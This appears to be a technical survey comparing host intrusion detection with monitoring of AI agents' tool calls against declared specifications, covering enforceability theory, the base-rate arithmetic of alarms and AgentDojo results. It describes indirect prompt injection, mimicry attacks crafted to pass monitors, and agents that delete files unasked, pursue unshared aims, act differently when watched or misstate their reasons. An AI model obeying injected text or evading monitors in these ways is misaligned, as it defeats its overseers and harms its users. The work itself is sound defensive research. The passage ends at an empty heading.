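# Monitoring AI agents' tool calls against declared specifications: evidence from host intrusion detection and from agents

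## Host intrusion detection, agent tool calls and declared specifications

A host intrusion detection system is software that monitors a single computer and raises an alarm when activity looks like a break-in or an abuse of privilege. One long-standing design records the requests that running programs make to the operating system and compares them with a description of how each program should behave. Researchers now apply the same design to AI agents, which are language models that act by sending structured requests to outside functions, for instance to send an email or pay a bill. A monitor can record these requests, and a person can specify beforehand which are acceptable.

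Monitoring an agent's calls against a declared specification raises two separate questions: does a departure show that something is wrong, and does the absence of departures show that all is well? A monitor could be right every time it raises an alarm and still miss most attacks, or it could catch every attack but raise so many alarms about harmless work that the real ones are hard to find. Much also depends on what the declaration covers, because people use the word "specification" for at least four different things.

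### System calls and the detectors that watch them

A program on a modern operating system can reach the disk or the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request to the kernel is a system call. On Unix, the family of operating systems used in the early research, `open` requests access to a file, `read` and `write` move data, and `fork` starts another process (a running instance of a program). Most calls carry arguments, such as a file's path. A trace is the ordered record of the calls in one run.

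In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) argued for monitoring system calls because code on a disk is unlikely to harm anything until it runs, and a running program does its damage through system calls. They restricted their work to privileged programs. A print program, for example, needs access to parts of the system that ordinary users cannot reach, so on Unix it runs with the rights of the superuser, who may do anything. Because these rights go far beyond what printing requires, a flaw in the program can give an intruder control of the whole machine. Privileged programs are also easier to describe than users. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, point out that such a program has one limited job and does it in much the same way over time, whereas users do many things and change their habits.

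Hofmeyr and colleagues assume that no real system will be secure, but that intrusion detection software can still find violations of the security policy by monitoring how the system behaves. They divide a detector into three components, which collect data, classify it and report the result, usually to an administrator. A host-based detector collects its data on one computer, while a network-based detector uses traffic or logs from many machines. Ko (1996), in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in a Distributed System*, calls intrusion detection an after-the-fact approach, in contrast to access controls, which determine beforehand who may open which file. Because a detector needs only a log of activity (the audit trail), administrators can add it to most systems already in use. It can also reveal insiders who accidentally or deliberately exceed their privileges.

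### One print program under three kinds of detector

Detectors differ in what they compare the trace with. The examples below all use the Unix command `lpr`, which sends a file to a printer. The signature and the specification are invented for illustration, but the learned profile is real.

Misuse detection raises an alarm when behaviour matches a known pattern of attack, called a signature. Suppose an intruder once exploited a flaw in `lpr` to overwrite the system's password file. A security expert could then add the signature "`lpr` opens the password file for writing", and the detector would raise an alarm whenever that event appeared in the audit trail. Signatures can also depend on context. Ko describes a signature from an early detector that treats a remote login as suspicious if somebody looked up the same account within the previous five seconds. A detector with the right signature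 is certain to catch a known intrusion, but it has no signature for a new attack or an undiscovered flaw. Ko adds that experts find it hard to write signatures that cover even all the variants of a known attack.

Anomaly detection raises an alarm when behaviour departs from a profile learned from past normal runs. Nobody has to know how an attack works, or even what the program is for. Forrest and colleagues ran `lpr` through its normal variations, recorded which system calls followed which at short range, and ended with a database of 534 normal patterns. Hofmeyr and colleagues illustrate a slightly different version with a very short trace:

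open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

(`mmap` places a file's contents in memory.) Sliding a window three calls wide along this trace gives five overlapping sequences. The first and last are identical, so the profile holds four: open-read-mmap, read-mmap-mmap, mmap-mmap-open and mmap-open-read. When a later run contains a sequence outside the profile, the detector counts a mismatch, and many mismatches make a strong signal. These early detectors ignored the calls' arguments, so they could register that `lpr` had opened a file at an unusual moment, but not which file.

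Specification-based detection raises an alarm when a program does something its specification does not allow. A person writes the specification based on the program's function and the site's security policy, as Ko began to do for Unix programs in the 1990s. A specification for the printing program `lpr` might allow it only to read the file the user named, create files in the print queue directory, and notify the printing service. Overwriting the password file would violate this specification even if the person who wrote it had never thought of that attack.

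A learned profile and a written specification both describe good behaviour and treat the rest as suspect, but they can differ on events that are harmless but rare. Hofmeyr and colleagues give the example of a process that runs out of disk space and executes its error-handling code. That path through the program is legal but not normal, and they wanted their detector to flag it. A monitor using a specification that allows for full disks would not flag it. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji report in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* that many of the anomalies their method found were not malicious, including failed print jobs. They count this as a benefit, because an administrator may want to hear about faults too. The same event can therefore be an anomaly without being a violation, so interpreting an alarm requires knowing whether the monitor used a profile or a specification.

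### How an agent calls a tool

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request together with descriptions of the available tools, and it produces either a final answer or a tool call: a structured request to run an outside function, with a name and arguments. The software around the model carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text, and the loop begins again. *TraceAegis* (2025), which proposes an anomaly detector for agents, puts this formally. At step *t* the agent has a history

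*h*ₜ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where each *a* is an action, such as a tool call, and each *o* is what came back. The agent's policy maps this history to the next action *a*ₜ. Everything a tool returns therefore becomes part of the input that determines what the agent does next. This is also how outsiders get a hold on agents.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside services. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of third-party MCP servers at over 20,000 by mid-2026. The client, which is the part of the agent's software that talks to a server, first sends a `tools/list` request and gets back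 a declaration of each tool. To use a tool, it sends a `tools/call` request.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current standard, uses a weather service as its running example. The declaration gives the name `get_weather`, a plain-English description ("Get current weather information for a location") and an input schema. The schema specifies the expected arguments in machine-readable form. In this example, the caller must supply a piece of text called `location`. A matching call consists of the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York". A server may add a display title, icons and an output schema, which specifies the form of the results. The list of tools may also change, so a monitor that relies on the declarations must use the version that was in force when the agent made the call.

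The declaration can also carry optional annotations about how the tool behaves. There are four yes-or-no hints:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool does not modify its environment. The default is no.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding. The default is yes.
- `idempotentHint`: a client can safely repeat the call with the same arguments. The default is no.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with an open world of outside parties. The default is yes.

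By default, a client should assume the worst of a tool without annotations. Annotations let client software, for example, skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool and show one before a deletion. But the server's author writes the annotations, and the protocol does not ensure that they are true. In a post about annotations, the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recalls that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and require clients to distrust it unless it comes from a trusted server. The post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one, and directs anyone who needs a guarantee to network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in a confined environment). Whether published declarations match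 what the tools do is a separate empirical question.

### Four things called a specification

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the December electricity bill. The agent opens the bill and calls the `send_money` tool with a recipient and an amount. A monitor could check this call against four kinds of declaration.

The simplest of these is the format of the call, which the input schema defines. The recipient must be text, the amount must be a number, and both are required. Some tools' schemas exclude much more than others. Another example in the MCP standard is a database tool, `execute_sql`, whose arguments are a region and a query, both plain text. A query that reads one row and a query that deletes a table both fit that schema. Format errors are also often innocent mistakes. The standard provides for a tool to report a badly written date back to the model so that the model can correct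 it and try again.

Permissions state which tools a given caller may use, and within what limits. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) list some typical rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, such as denying a `send_money` call above a set amount or confining the agent to a list of tools drawn up for the task. A monitor can check each call against such a rule as it arrives, with little or no memory of earlier calls. MCP partly supports permissions, since a server may show each client only the tools that its authorisation covers, but whoever runs the agent has to set any limit on payments.

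A specification of allowed order applies to the whole trace. Kekatos and colleagues use the rule that an irreversible action on an object requires earlier approval for that same object. A monitor cannot tell from a deletion alone whether the agent has followed this rule, so it has to keep a record of approvals and the objects they cover. Order rules may also include time limits, such as consent expiring after 24 hours. An MCP declaration has no field for such rules. Some order still arises indirectly. In the standard's shopping example, an agent cannot add an item to a basket until another tool has created the basket and returned its identifier. Ko's specifications for Unix programs described valid sequences of operations, so they covered both order and permission.

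The remaining check is whether the call serves the user's purpose, which was to pay the electricity company the amount on the bill. A payment to somebody else could have the right format, fall below the limit and follow an approval, and still be wrong. The declaration of `send_money` cannot rule out such a payment, because its author knew nothing of this user or this bill. The purpose appears only in the user's request, usually in a sentence or two of ordinary language that leaves much unsaid.

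Part of a purpose can sometimes be written as a rule that a monitor can check. Kekatos and colleagues observe that a transfer is dangerous because of where its payee came from. If the trace includes provenance, the record of where a value used in a call came from, a monitor can test whether the account number came from the bill or from an unrelated email. But whether the text of a message serves the user's request depends on its meaning, and Kekatos and colleagues say their kind of monitor cannot decide such questions.

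A claim that an agent "stayed within its specification" is hard to assess without knowing whether the specification covers the format of tool calls, their permissions, their order or their purpose. Most tools already have a specified format, because the protocol requires an input schema. The operator has to work out and write down the permissions and order, and the purpose changes with every request.

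### Subverted agents and misbehaving agents

A language model takes in its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it has no formal way to tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this with text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct injection, in which a user's input overrides the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, in which the text sits in material that the agent retrieves, such as an email or a web page. For example, a user may ask for a summary of the inbox when one of the messages contains an instruction to forward a security code to a stranger.

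An agent that an outsider steers in this way is a subverted agent. An agent can also misbehave of its own accord. It might delete files that nobody asked it to delete because that seemed a quick way to finish the job, or it might pursue an aim that its user does not share. The difference matters for detection because a subverted agent's trace usually contains text from outside that an investigator can find, and a point after which the calls stop serving the user, while an agent that misbehaves by itself may leave neither. Host security has long made a similar distinction between outside intruders and other problems, such as Ko's errant insiders or the plain faults that Forrest and colleagues detected.

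King and colleagues include cases that fit neither description. In some, someone has tampered with the tool's code, so the agent makes a proper call but the tool also does something else. In others, a user requests harm under the cover of an innocent task. The agent is then obeying its user, and its calls may match the user's purpose exactly.

Much of the evidence on agent monitors comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built to test prompt injection. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools between them. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 test cases. Code checks the final state of the simulated accounts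 to see whether the user and the attacker each succeeded, so no language model has to act as judge. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports using it to test 13 models from six providers. AgentDojo covers only agents subverted by an outsider. *StepGuard* (2026) supplements it with AgentHarm, where the user's own request is malicious, and with the newer AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes some helpful third-party instructions, so an agent cannot simply ignore all of them.

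### The parts side by side

When an agent calls a tool that reads a file, the process running the tool still has to request the file from the kernel through a system call, so a monitor can record the event at either level. King and colleagues recorded both levels for the same sessions, which averaged about 3,500 low-level events each. *AegisMCP* (2025), which presents a detector for smart homes, notes that operating-system monitoring captures system calls but not the meaning of an agent's plan. A monitor at the tool level, such as the passive design in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), has the names, arguments and responses of tool calls, but it cannot directly observe what a tool does while running.

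The table matches the parts of host monitoring with the parts that play the same roles in agent monitoring. It does not show how similar the two are in practice.

| Part | Host monitoring | Agent monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor watches | A running program, often a privileged one | A language model with access to tools |
| Unit of action | System call, with arguments | Tool call, with a name and arguments |
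| What carries out the request | The kernel | An MCP server or a tool built into the agent's software |
| Record of a run | Audit trail or trace of system calls | Trace of messages, tool calls and results |
| Statement of format | The operating system's definition of each call | The tool's input schema |
| Statement of permissions | Access controls; the operations a specification allows | Lists of allowed tools; limits on arguments |
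| Statement of order | Valid sequences of operations for one program | Rules such as "approval before deletion" |
| Purpose | The job the program exists to do | The user's request, new for each task |
| Learned profile | Short call sequences from normal runs | Patterns of tool calls from normal runs |
| Signature of a known attack | Events in the audit trail that match a past intrusion | Calls or text that match a past attack |
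| Trouble from outside | An intruder who exploits a flaw in the program | An outsider who plants a prompt injection or tampers with a tool |
| Trouble from inside | Insiders who exceed their privileges; faults and misconfiguration | An agent that misbehaves of its own accord; a user who requests harm |

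## What watching calls can and cannot establish in principle

A monitor sorts runs by one test, while the owner of the system would sort them by another. Three sets of traces make the difference precise. Let *P* be the traces that the system can produce, including those it would produce under attack. Let *A* be the traces that the specification accepts, and let *I* be the traces that serve the owner's intent. The monitor raises an alarm when a run falls outside *A*, but the owner wants an alarm when a run falls outside *I*. Only traces in *P* ever occur, and each of them lands in one of four cells:

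| | Serves the owner's intent (in *I*) | Does not serve it (outside *I*) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification accepts it (in *A*) | Harmless run, no alarm | Missed attack or fault |
| Specification rejects it (outside *A*) | False alarm | Correct alarm |

An incomplete specification can cause false alarms by omitting a permission and misses by omitting a prohibition, and one specification can easily do both. The `lpr` specification, for example, covers only the user's file, the print queue and the printing service. If `lpr` also wrote a line to a log and the specification's author forgot to allow it, every ordinary print job would raise an alarm. If the author also set no limit on the size of queue files, a run that filled the disk would pass.

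Whether a gap in the rules does harm also depends on the set *P*. A gap about deletion is harmless while an agent has no tool that deletes. If somebody adds such a tool, *P* grows. A specification that lists what is allowed will then reject the new calls by default, wanted or not, while one that lists what is forbidden will accept them.

Learned profiles can fail in the same two ways. Forrest and colleagues attribute false positives to profiles that generalise too little from the training runs, and false negatives to profiles that generalise too much. (A model derived from the program's code accepts every path in the code, including paths that no normal run uses.)

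### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Some policies are out of reach for any monitor, however carefully somebody writes them down. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. In this theory a policy can be any condition on the whole set of runs that a program might have. Watching narrows that down a good deal. The monitor has only one run in front of it, so the policy must judge each run by itself. The monitor has no access to the future, so if it rejects the beginning of a run, it must reject every continuation as well. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. If σ is a run and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps, this last condition reads:

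σ is unacceptable ⇒ for some *i*, σ[..*i*] is already unacceptable.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties: they require that some "bad thing" never happens.

One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this, "no file read yet" and "file read". It changes state at the first read and rejects any send after that. Access rules are also safety properties, and so is the rule that an agent needs approval for an object before deleting it. Enforcing such a rule depends on how its terms are defined. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some far from obvious, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all.

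A promise that nobody will wait forever for a resource is not a safety property, because any finite wait might still end with the resource being granted. Adding a deadline makes it one. But a monitor cannot enforce a deadline measured in seconds, because it can stop the program but cannot stop time from passing. It could still raise an alarm when the deadline passes, so it can detect this violation even though it cannot prevent it. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe.

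Information flow is a more serious exception. Whether a message gives away a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single trace doesn't show that. Monitors meant to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that guarantees there are none, such as the ban on sending after reading. In terms of the three sets, the author shrinks *A* until it lies inside *I*, which causes false alarms about harmless messages. In the extreme case, the policy prevents every violation by accepting no runs at all.

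Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends Schneider's result to agents. The monitor is a gate that allows or blocks each tool call before it takes effect, because nobody can recall an email or a payment afterwards. Ray proves that a deterministic gate can enforce a policy without ever blocking a compliant run if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can remember enough to recognise acceptable beginnings of a run. To enforce a daily cap on transfers, the gate must keep a running total for each recipient, while to enforce a ban on sending after the user revokes access, it only has to remember whether access was revoked. No such gate can enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because the confirmation may never come if the gate allows the payment, and blocking the payment may interrupt a compliant run.

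The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to every question it needs to apply the policy. That is realistic for "is the total below the cap?", but much less so for "does this email contain personal data?", which only a fallible judge such as another language model can answer. With a fallible judge, there is a trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless calls. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that this trade-off has a frontier that no combination of judges working from the same information can beat, although better information can move the frontier.

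More expressive rule languages can also make specifications harder to check. If a language has two counters that can both increase and decrease, no algorithm can decide for every specification whether it forbids anything. Ray describes a narrower language that can still express caps and revocation, and in which a program can check whether a specification forbids anything.

### How much of a run the monitor records

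The information a monitor records limits what it can do. *A Formal Framework for Program Anomaly Detection* (Shu, Yao and Ryder, 2015) gives a way to rank monitors of ordinary programs by how much they record. It calls the sequence of all instructions executed in a self-contained part of a run the precise trace. Recording this would slow the program far too much, so real monitors record only a selection, such as the system calls, which the paper calls a practical trace. Many precise traces can leave the same practical trace, because runs can differ in details that the monitor does not record. The paper defines a monitor's precision as the average number of precise traces behind each practical trace it accepts, so a smaller number is better.

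Precision is separate from the scope of the norm, Shu and colleagues' term for the choice of which practical traces to accept. Two monitors with identical records can accept different traces. Adjusting the threshold of a probabilistic model changes only which traces it accepts, so better statistics cannot recover a distinction that the record has lost.

The framework has four main levels, which correspond to classes of formal language:

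| Level | What the model of normal behaviour can express | Example or limit |
|---|---|---|
| L-4 | Single events, each judged alone | Can flag one suspicious file argument, but no order |
| L-3 | Which events may follow which (regular languages) | The short call sequences of Forrest and colleagues; cannot match a function's return to the call that started it |
| L-2 | Nested function calls and returns (context-free languages) | Needs a record of activity inside the program, beyond its system calls |
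| L-1 | Relations between events far apart in the run (context-sensitive languages) | In theory as precise as the program itself |

A method's level indicates its potential but does not guarantee its performance. An L-3 method that checks arguments may catch attacks missed by an L-2 method that does not check them.

The ranking's top level is an ideal monitor that can tell apart any two precise traces. A program on a real machine has finite memory, which makes it equivalent to a linear bounded automaton (a Turing machine with a limited tape), and Shu and colleagues use this to prove that the ideal monitor is equivalent to the same kind of machine. They also explain that nobody can build it efficiently, because a program has infinitely many normal traces and working out which traces are normal takes more than polynomial time. In 2015 they found no commercial product beyond L-3. Recording activity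 inside a program could more than double its running time, while industry usually tolerated a slowdown of about 5%.

Even an ideal monitor can detect every anomalous trace only if somebody has specified what counts as normal. Perfect records would show exactly what the program did, but somebody would still have to write down which of those actions the owner wanted.

### What a clean trace is worth

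Because no practical monitor reaches the theoretical limit, Shu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can always construct a mimicry attack, in which the monitor accepts every call it observes. This conclusion seems somewhat stronger than their argument supports. The limit implies that a practical monitor cannot tell some different runs apart, but whether any of those runs achieves something an attacker wants depends on the program and the specification. Shu and colleagues themselves expect the room for such attacks to shrink as monitors become more precise.

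A clean trace establishes that the recorded calls broke none of the declared rules, but only if two of Schneider's assumptions hold. The record must be correct and complete, and the program must be unable to interfere with the monitor. A clean trace is stronger evidence of good behaviour when a bad run would have been more likely to raise an alarm. Accidental failures, such as a program fault or an agent deleting files by mistake, are not designed to fit the specification, so a clean trace may be fairly good evidence that none occurred. It is much weaker evidence that no attack occurred, because an attacker may have studied the specification and chosen calls that it allows.

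*Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares AI agents with malware, whose analysts have long faced the problem that many actions have both innocent and harmful uses. An upload to a cloud folder, for example, could be theft or a backup. An action can also look harmless but do damage in context, such as approving a transaction or suppressing an alert. The paper concludes that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", above all for a subject that may change its behaviour when watched. This is too strong as a general rule, because if a monitor would have caught most bad runs, the lack of an alarm is some evidence that a run was harmless. It fits best where the subject adapts, since nobody then knows how likely the monitor was to catch a bad run.

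Forrest and colleagues collected several of defenders' replies to mimicry in 2008. One is that an attacker needs to know precisely what counts as normal on the target machine, which varies from site to site. In their profiles of `lpr`, only 29% of the distinct call sequences from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also appeared in the profile from the University of New Mexico. They say that nobody had thoroughly investigated how far this variation defeats mimicry in practice. The reply also depends on the profile being local and hard to guess. A declared specification is often the same everywhere, and the attacker may be able to read it, so agents monitored against published tool declarations would get little of this protection.

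Another reply is to record more about each call. Checking a call's arguments, or where in the program it came from, can distinguish runs that looked identical before. This can slow down the monitoring of system calls. In one experiment that Forrest and colleagues describe, adding arguments made the monitor run 4 to 10 times more slowly. Recording arguments is easier for monitors of agents, because every tool call includes both a name and arguments.

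The remaining reply is to add other defences. Forrest and colleagues concede that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any system-call monitor used alone. Primary Response, a commercial product based on their method, therefore had one layer to keep foreign code from running and another to block anomalous calls that changed files. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim made for the monitor, which now has to detect only some of the subverted programs that get past the other layers, rather than every subverted program.

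### Machine-checked guarantees

People can sometimes prove that every run a monitor accepts obeys a given policy. Song, Alves-Foss and colleagues (2003), in *Using ACL2 to Verify Security Properties of Specification-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, did this for SHIM, which checks privileged Unix programs against hand-written specifications. Using ACL2, software that checks mathematical proofs, they proved that if a file-transfer server's log passes SHIM's specification, the server has obeyed the policy that only the superuser, or someone using the official password-changing program, may alter the password file. The result covers unknown attacks as well as known ones, which testing against a list of attacks cannot do.

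The proof needed assumptions that SHIM does not check, including that the password file has the proper access permissions and that no user's home directory is `/etc`, where the password file is stored. The second assumption is needed because the specification lets the server work on files under a user's home directory. Song and colleagues suggest leaving these settings to other security tools. They also say that a monitor improves security if installing it lets the same policy hold under weaker assumptions. The theorem closes the gap between *A* and one written policy about one file, which is a small part of what an owner intends.

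*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked definitions for AI agents that follow a fixed plan. In these agents, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a list of steps before the agent reads any untrusted content. The language model then carries out steps such as summarising an email, and a monitor allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content.

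The classical definition of a secure system, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on the user's private data. A useful agent will often fail this test. If Alice's assistant answers meeting requests with her free times, then what it sends depends on her calendar, as she wants. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted content. Two runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ leak the secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if

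Sec(*r*₁) = σ₁, Sec(*r*₂) = σ₂, Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂), Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂).

Two runs of an agent leak secrets if they contain those secrets, the attacker supplies the same content in both, and the attacker observes different things. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair of runs, the reference agent also has two runs that leak the same secrets, even if the attacker has to send it different content to get them. The task thus determines what the agent may disclose, and nobody has to write a separate release policy.

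This definition compares runs with each other, so a monitor cannot check it on a single trace. Someone must first prove that a simpler rule is enough, and the monitor can then enforce that rule. Dongol's main theorem concerns one such rule, called a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. The fence is close to Schneider's ban on sending after reading. With a fence in place, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's outgoing messages. Differences in the number of messages do not count as leaks at this level.

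The theorem covers any model, however susceptible to injection, as long as each injection triggers a single call and the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not cover a model if when it follows them depends on a secret or on the monitor's replies. For runs that may never end, the model must also eventually stop following injections.

The system around the model has to meet seven further assumptions:

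- A trusted program carries out the plan, so the model cannot skip or change steps.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- Refused requests have no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker cannot observe the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
- A new session clears everything that the model retained from untrusted content.
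- The attacker cannot write to the sources that the agent treats as trusted.

Dongol notes that test software like AgentDojo's, which checks and executes every call itself, satisfies the second and third of these assumptions. An agent violates the assumptions if its memory persists across sessions or its browser bypasses the monitor.

Dongol also works through 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and whether the other six are secure depends on what the attacker can see or what the model can do. Most of the ten "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in that example. In one comparison, an injected call can use up Alice's approval and leak private data if her approval covers any use of the sending tool. If she instead approves the exact message, the messages the attacker sees reveal nothing private, though their timing still can.

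Restricting tools can also block legitimate work. An agent that must reply after reading an email cannot do so if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that denies every call is trivially secure in this sense, so evaluators must test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

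Dongol addresses only part of security against prompt injection, excluding injections that make an agent do something harmful without leaking anything, such as paying the wrong person. Dongol also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. This excludes the ordinary loop in which the model picks each tool call after reading the last result.

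### An allowed call for the wrong purpose

One of Dongol's secure examples shows what such a proof does not rule out. Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Someone sends an email that does not request a meeting but contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant sends it. This counts as secure under relative security, because the sender could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting. But Alice did not authorise the assistant to send it in this case. The assistant used an allowed tool with valid arguments in an allowed order, and the only thing wrong was the reason for the call.

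Ray built a test that isolates this problem. It takes the final call from 123 AgentDojo task plans and makes two versions of each case, with byte-identical calls and instruction text. The instruction comes from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A monitor that examines only the call must score 50%, the same as guessing, so the deciding information can lie entirely outside the call. When Ray also gave language models the context, a 3-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as worse in 56% of pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model in 97%, counting ties as half. The test measures sensitivity to who gave the instruction, and Ray does not present it as a measure of accuracy on real traces.

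Provenance can supply some of that information, if the record is trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues caution that their more discriminating policies depend on trace content that an attacker can write into. Provenance also helps little when no outsider is involved. If an agent misreads the user's request and pays the wrong supplier, every instruction in the trace may come from the user. Researchers can replay recorded runs to estimate how often harmful runs lack any structural sign.

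Another approach is to make the agent state its purpose. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes software that requires coding agents to declare their intent in a fixed format with every tool call, and checks each declaration against the effects it observes. This can expose a call that does something other than what the agent declared. But if an agent declares a payment to the wrong person and then makes that payment, the check finds no mismatch. *EPISTEME* also cites evidence that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent the real reason for its answer.

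A fallible judge must therefore often decide whether a call serves the user's purpose, with the trade-off that Ray describes. Ray had 23 models score 97 user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, given as bare instructions. With a threshold set to keep misses below 10%, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. The threshold had to be very cautious because there were so few harmful examples to calibrate on, so a larger sample might well reduce the share of legitimate tasks blocked.

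## False alarms and the arithmetic of rare attacks

A detection rate and a false positive rate describe how a monitor performs on runs already labeled harmful or harmless. Someone who receives an alarm has no such labels and wants to know how likely the alarm is to be real. That probability also depends on the base rate of attacks, and when attacks are rare, it can be very low even for a monitor that does well in tests.

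### Axelsson's calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to illustrate the problem. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook how rare the disease is.

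The same reasoning applies to intrusions. Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(attack | alarm) = Pr(alarm | attack) × Pr(attack) / Pr(alarm),

where the vertical bar means "given". An alarm can come from an attack or from harmless activity, so

Pr(alarm) = Pr(alarm | attack) × Pr(attack) + Pr(alarm | harmless) × Pr(harmless).

Pr(alarm | attack) is the detection rate, Pr(alarm | harmless) is the false positive rate, and Pr(attack) is the base rate.

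Axelsson imagines a small site with a few tens of Unix workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. There are one or two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects about ten records. Taking the higher figure, 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, so the base rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵. (Counting each block of ten records as one event gives the same rate, two events in 100,000.) With a perfect detection rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000,

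Pr(attack | alarm) = 2 × 10⁻⁵ / (2 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.99998 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 2/3.

Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces the share of alarms that are real only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

The demand for a false positive rate near 1 in 100,000 is based on how many false alarms Axelsson thought an operator would tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that people stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate must be no higher than the detection rate multiplied by the odds of an attack. At a 70% detection rate, the limit is 1.4 in 100,000.

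In an earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that even detectors with written policies could reach this level while catching 50–70% of intrusions. Axelsson also warned designers against including any rule with even a remote chance of firing on benign activity. By 2000, the published results were more mixed. Several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, but a few came close to the requirement.

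By the same calculation, a record at Axelsson's site that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless. This is not evidence that the detector works well, because one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of records correctly.

### The same calculation for an agent

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor, which raised an alarm in 70.1% of the runs where an attack succeeded and in 29.3% of the harmless runs. If we assume that outsiders subvert one run in 1,000, then 100 of every 100,000 runs are subverted. The monitor would catch about 70 of these but raise an alarm in about 29,270 of the 99,900 harmless runs, so about one alarm in 420 would be real.

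| Assumed share of runs subverted | Real alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7,010 | 26,370 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 701 | 29,007 | 1 in 42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 29,271 | 1 in 420 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 29,297 | 1 in 4,200 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, so the last column depends almost entirely on the assumed base rate. Uncertainty about the monitor's false positive rate matters less. That rate comes from only 123 harmless runs and has a 95% interval of 22.0% to 37.8%, which would put the third row between 1 in 315 and 1 in 540. For half of the alarms to be real at the third row's base rate, the monitor could raise an alarm in only about one in 1,400 harmless runs.

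In the replayed runs, by contrast, 98% of the monitor's alarms came from attacked runs. It raised an alarm in 2,292 of the 6,680 attacked runs and in 36 of the harmless ones. The percentage is this high only because the benchmark contains so many attacked runs.

It also matters whether the base rate counts attempted or successful attacks. In these recordings, 28.9% of attacks succeeded. The monitor raised an alarm in 34.3% of all attacked runs, not much more often than in harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 contained an attempt and 28.9% of attempts succeeded, only about one alarm in 1,450 would come from a run with a subverted agent.

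### Calls, runs and days

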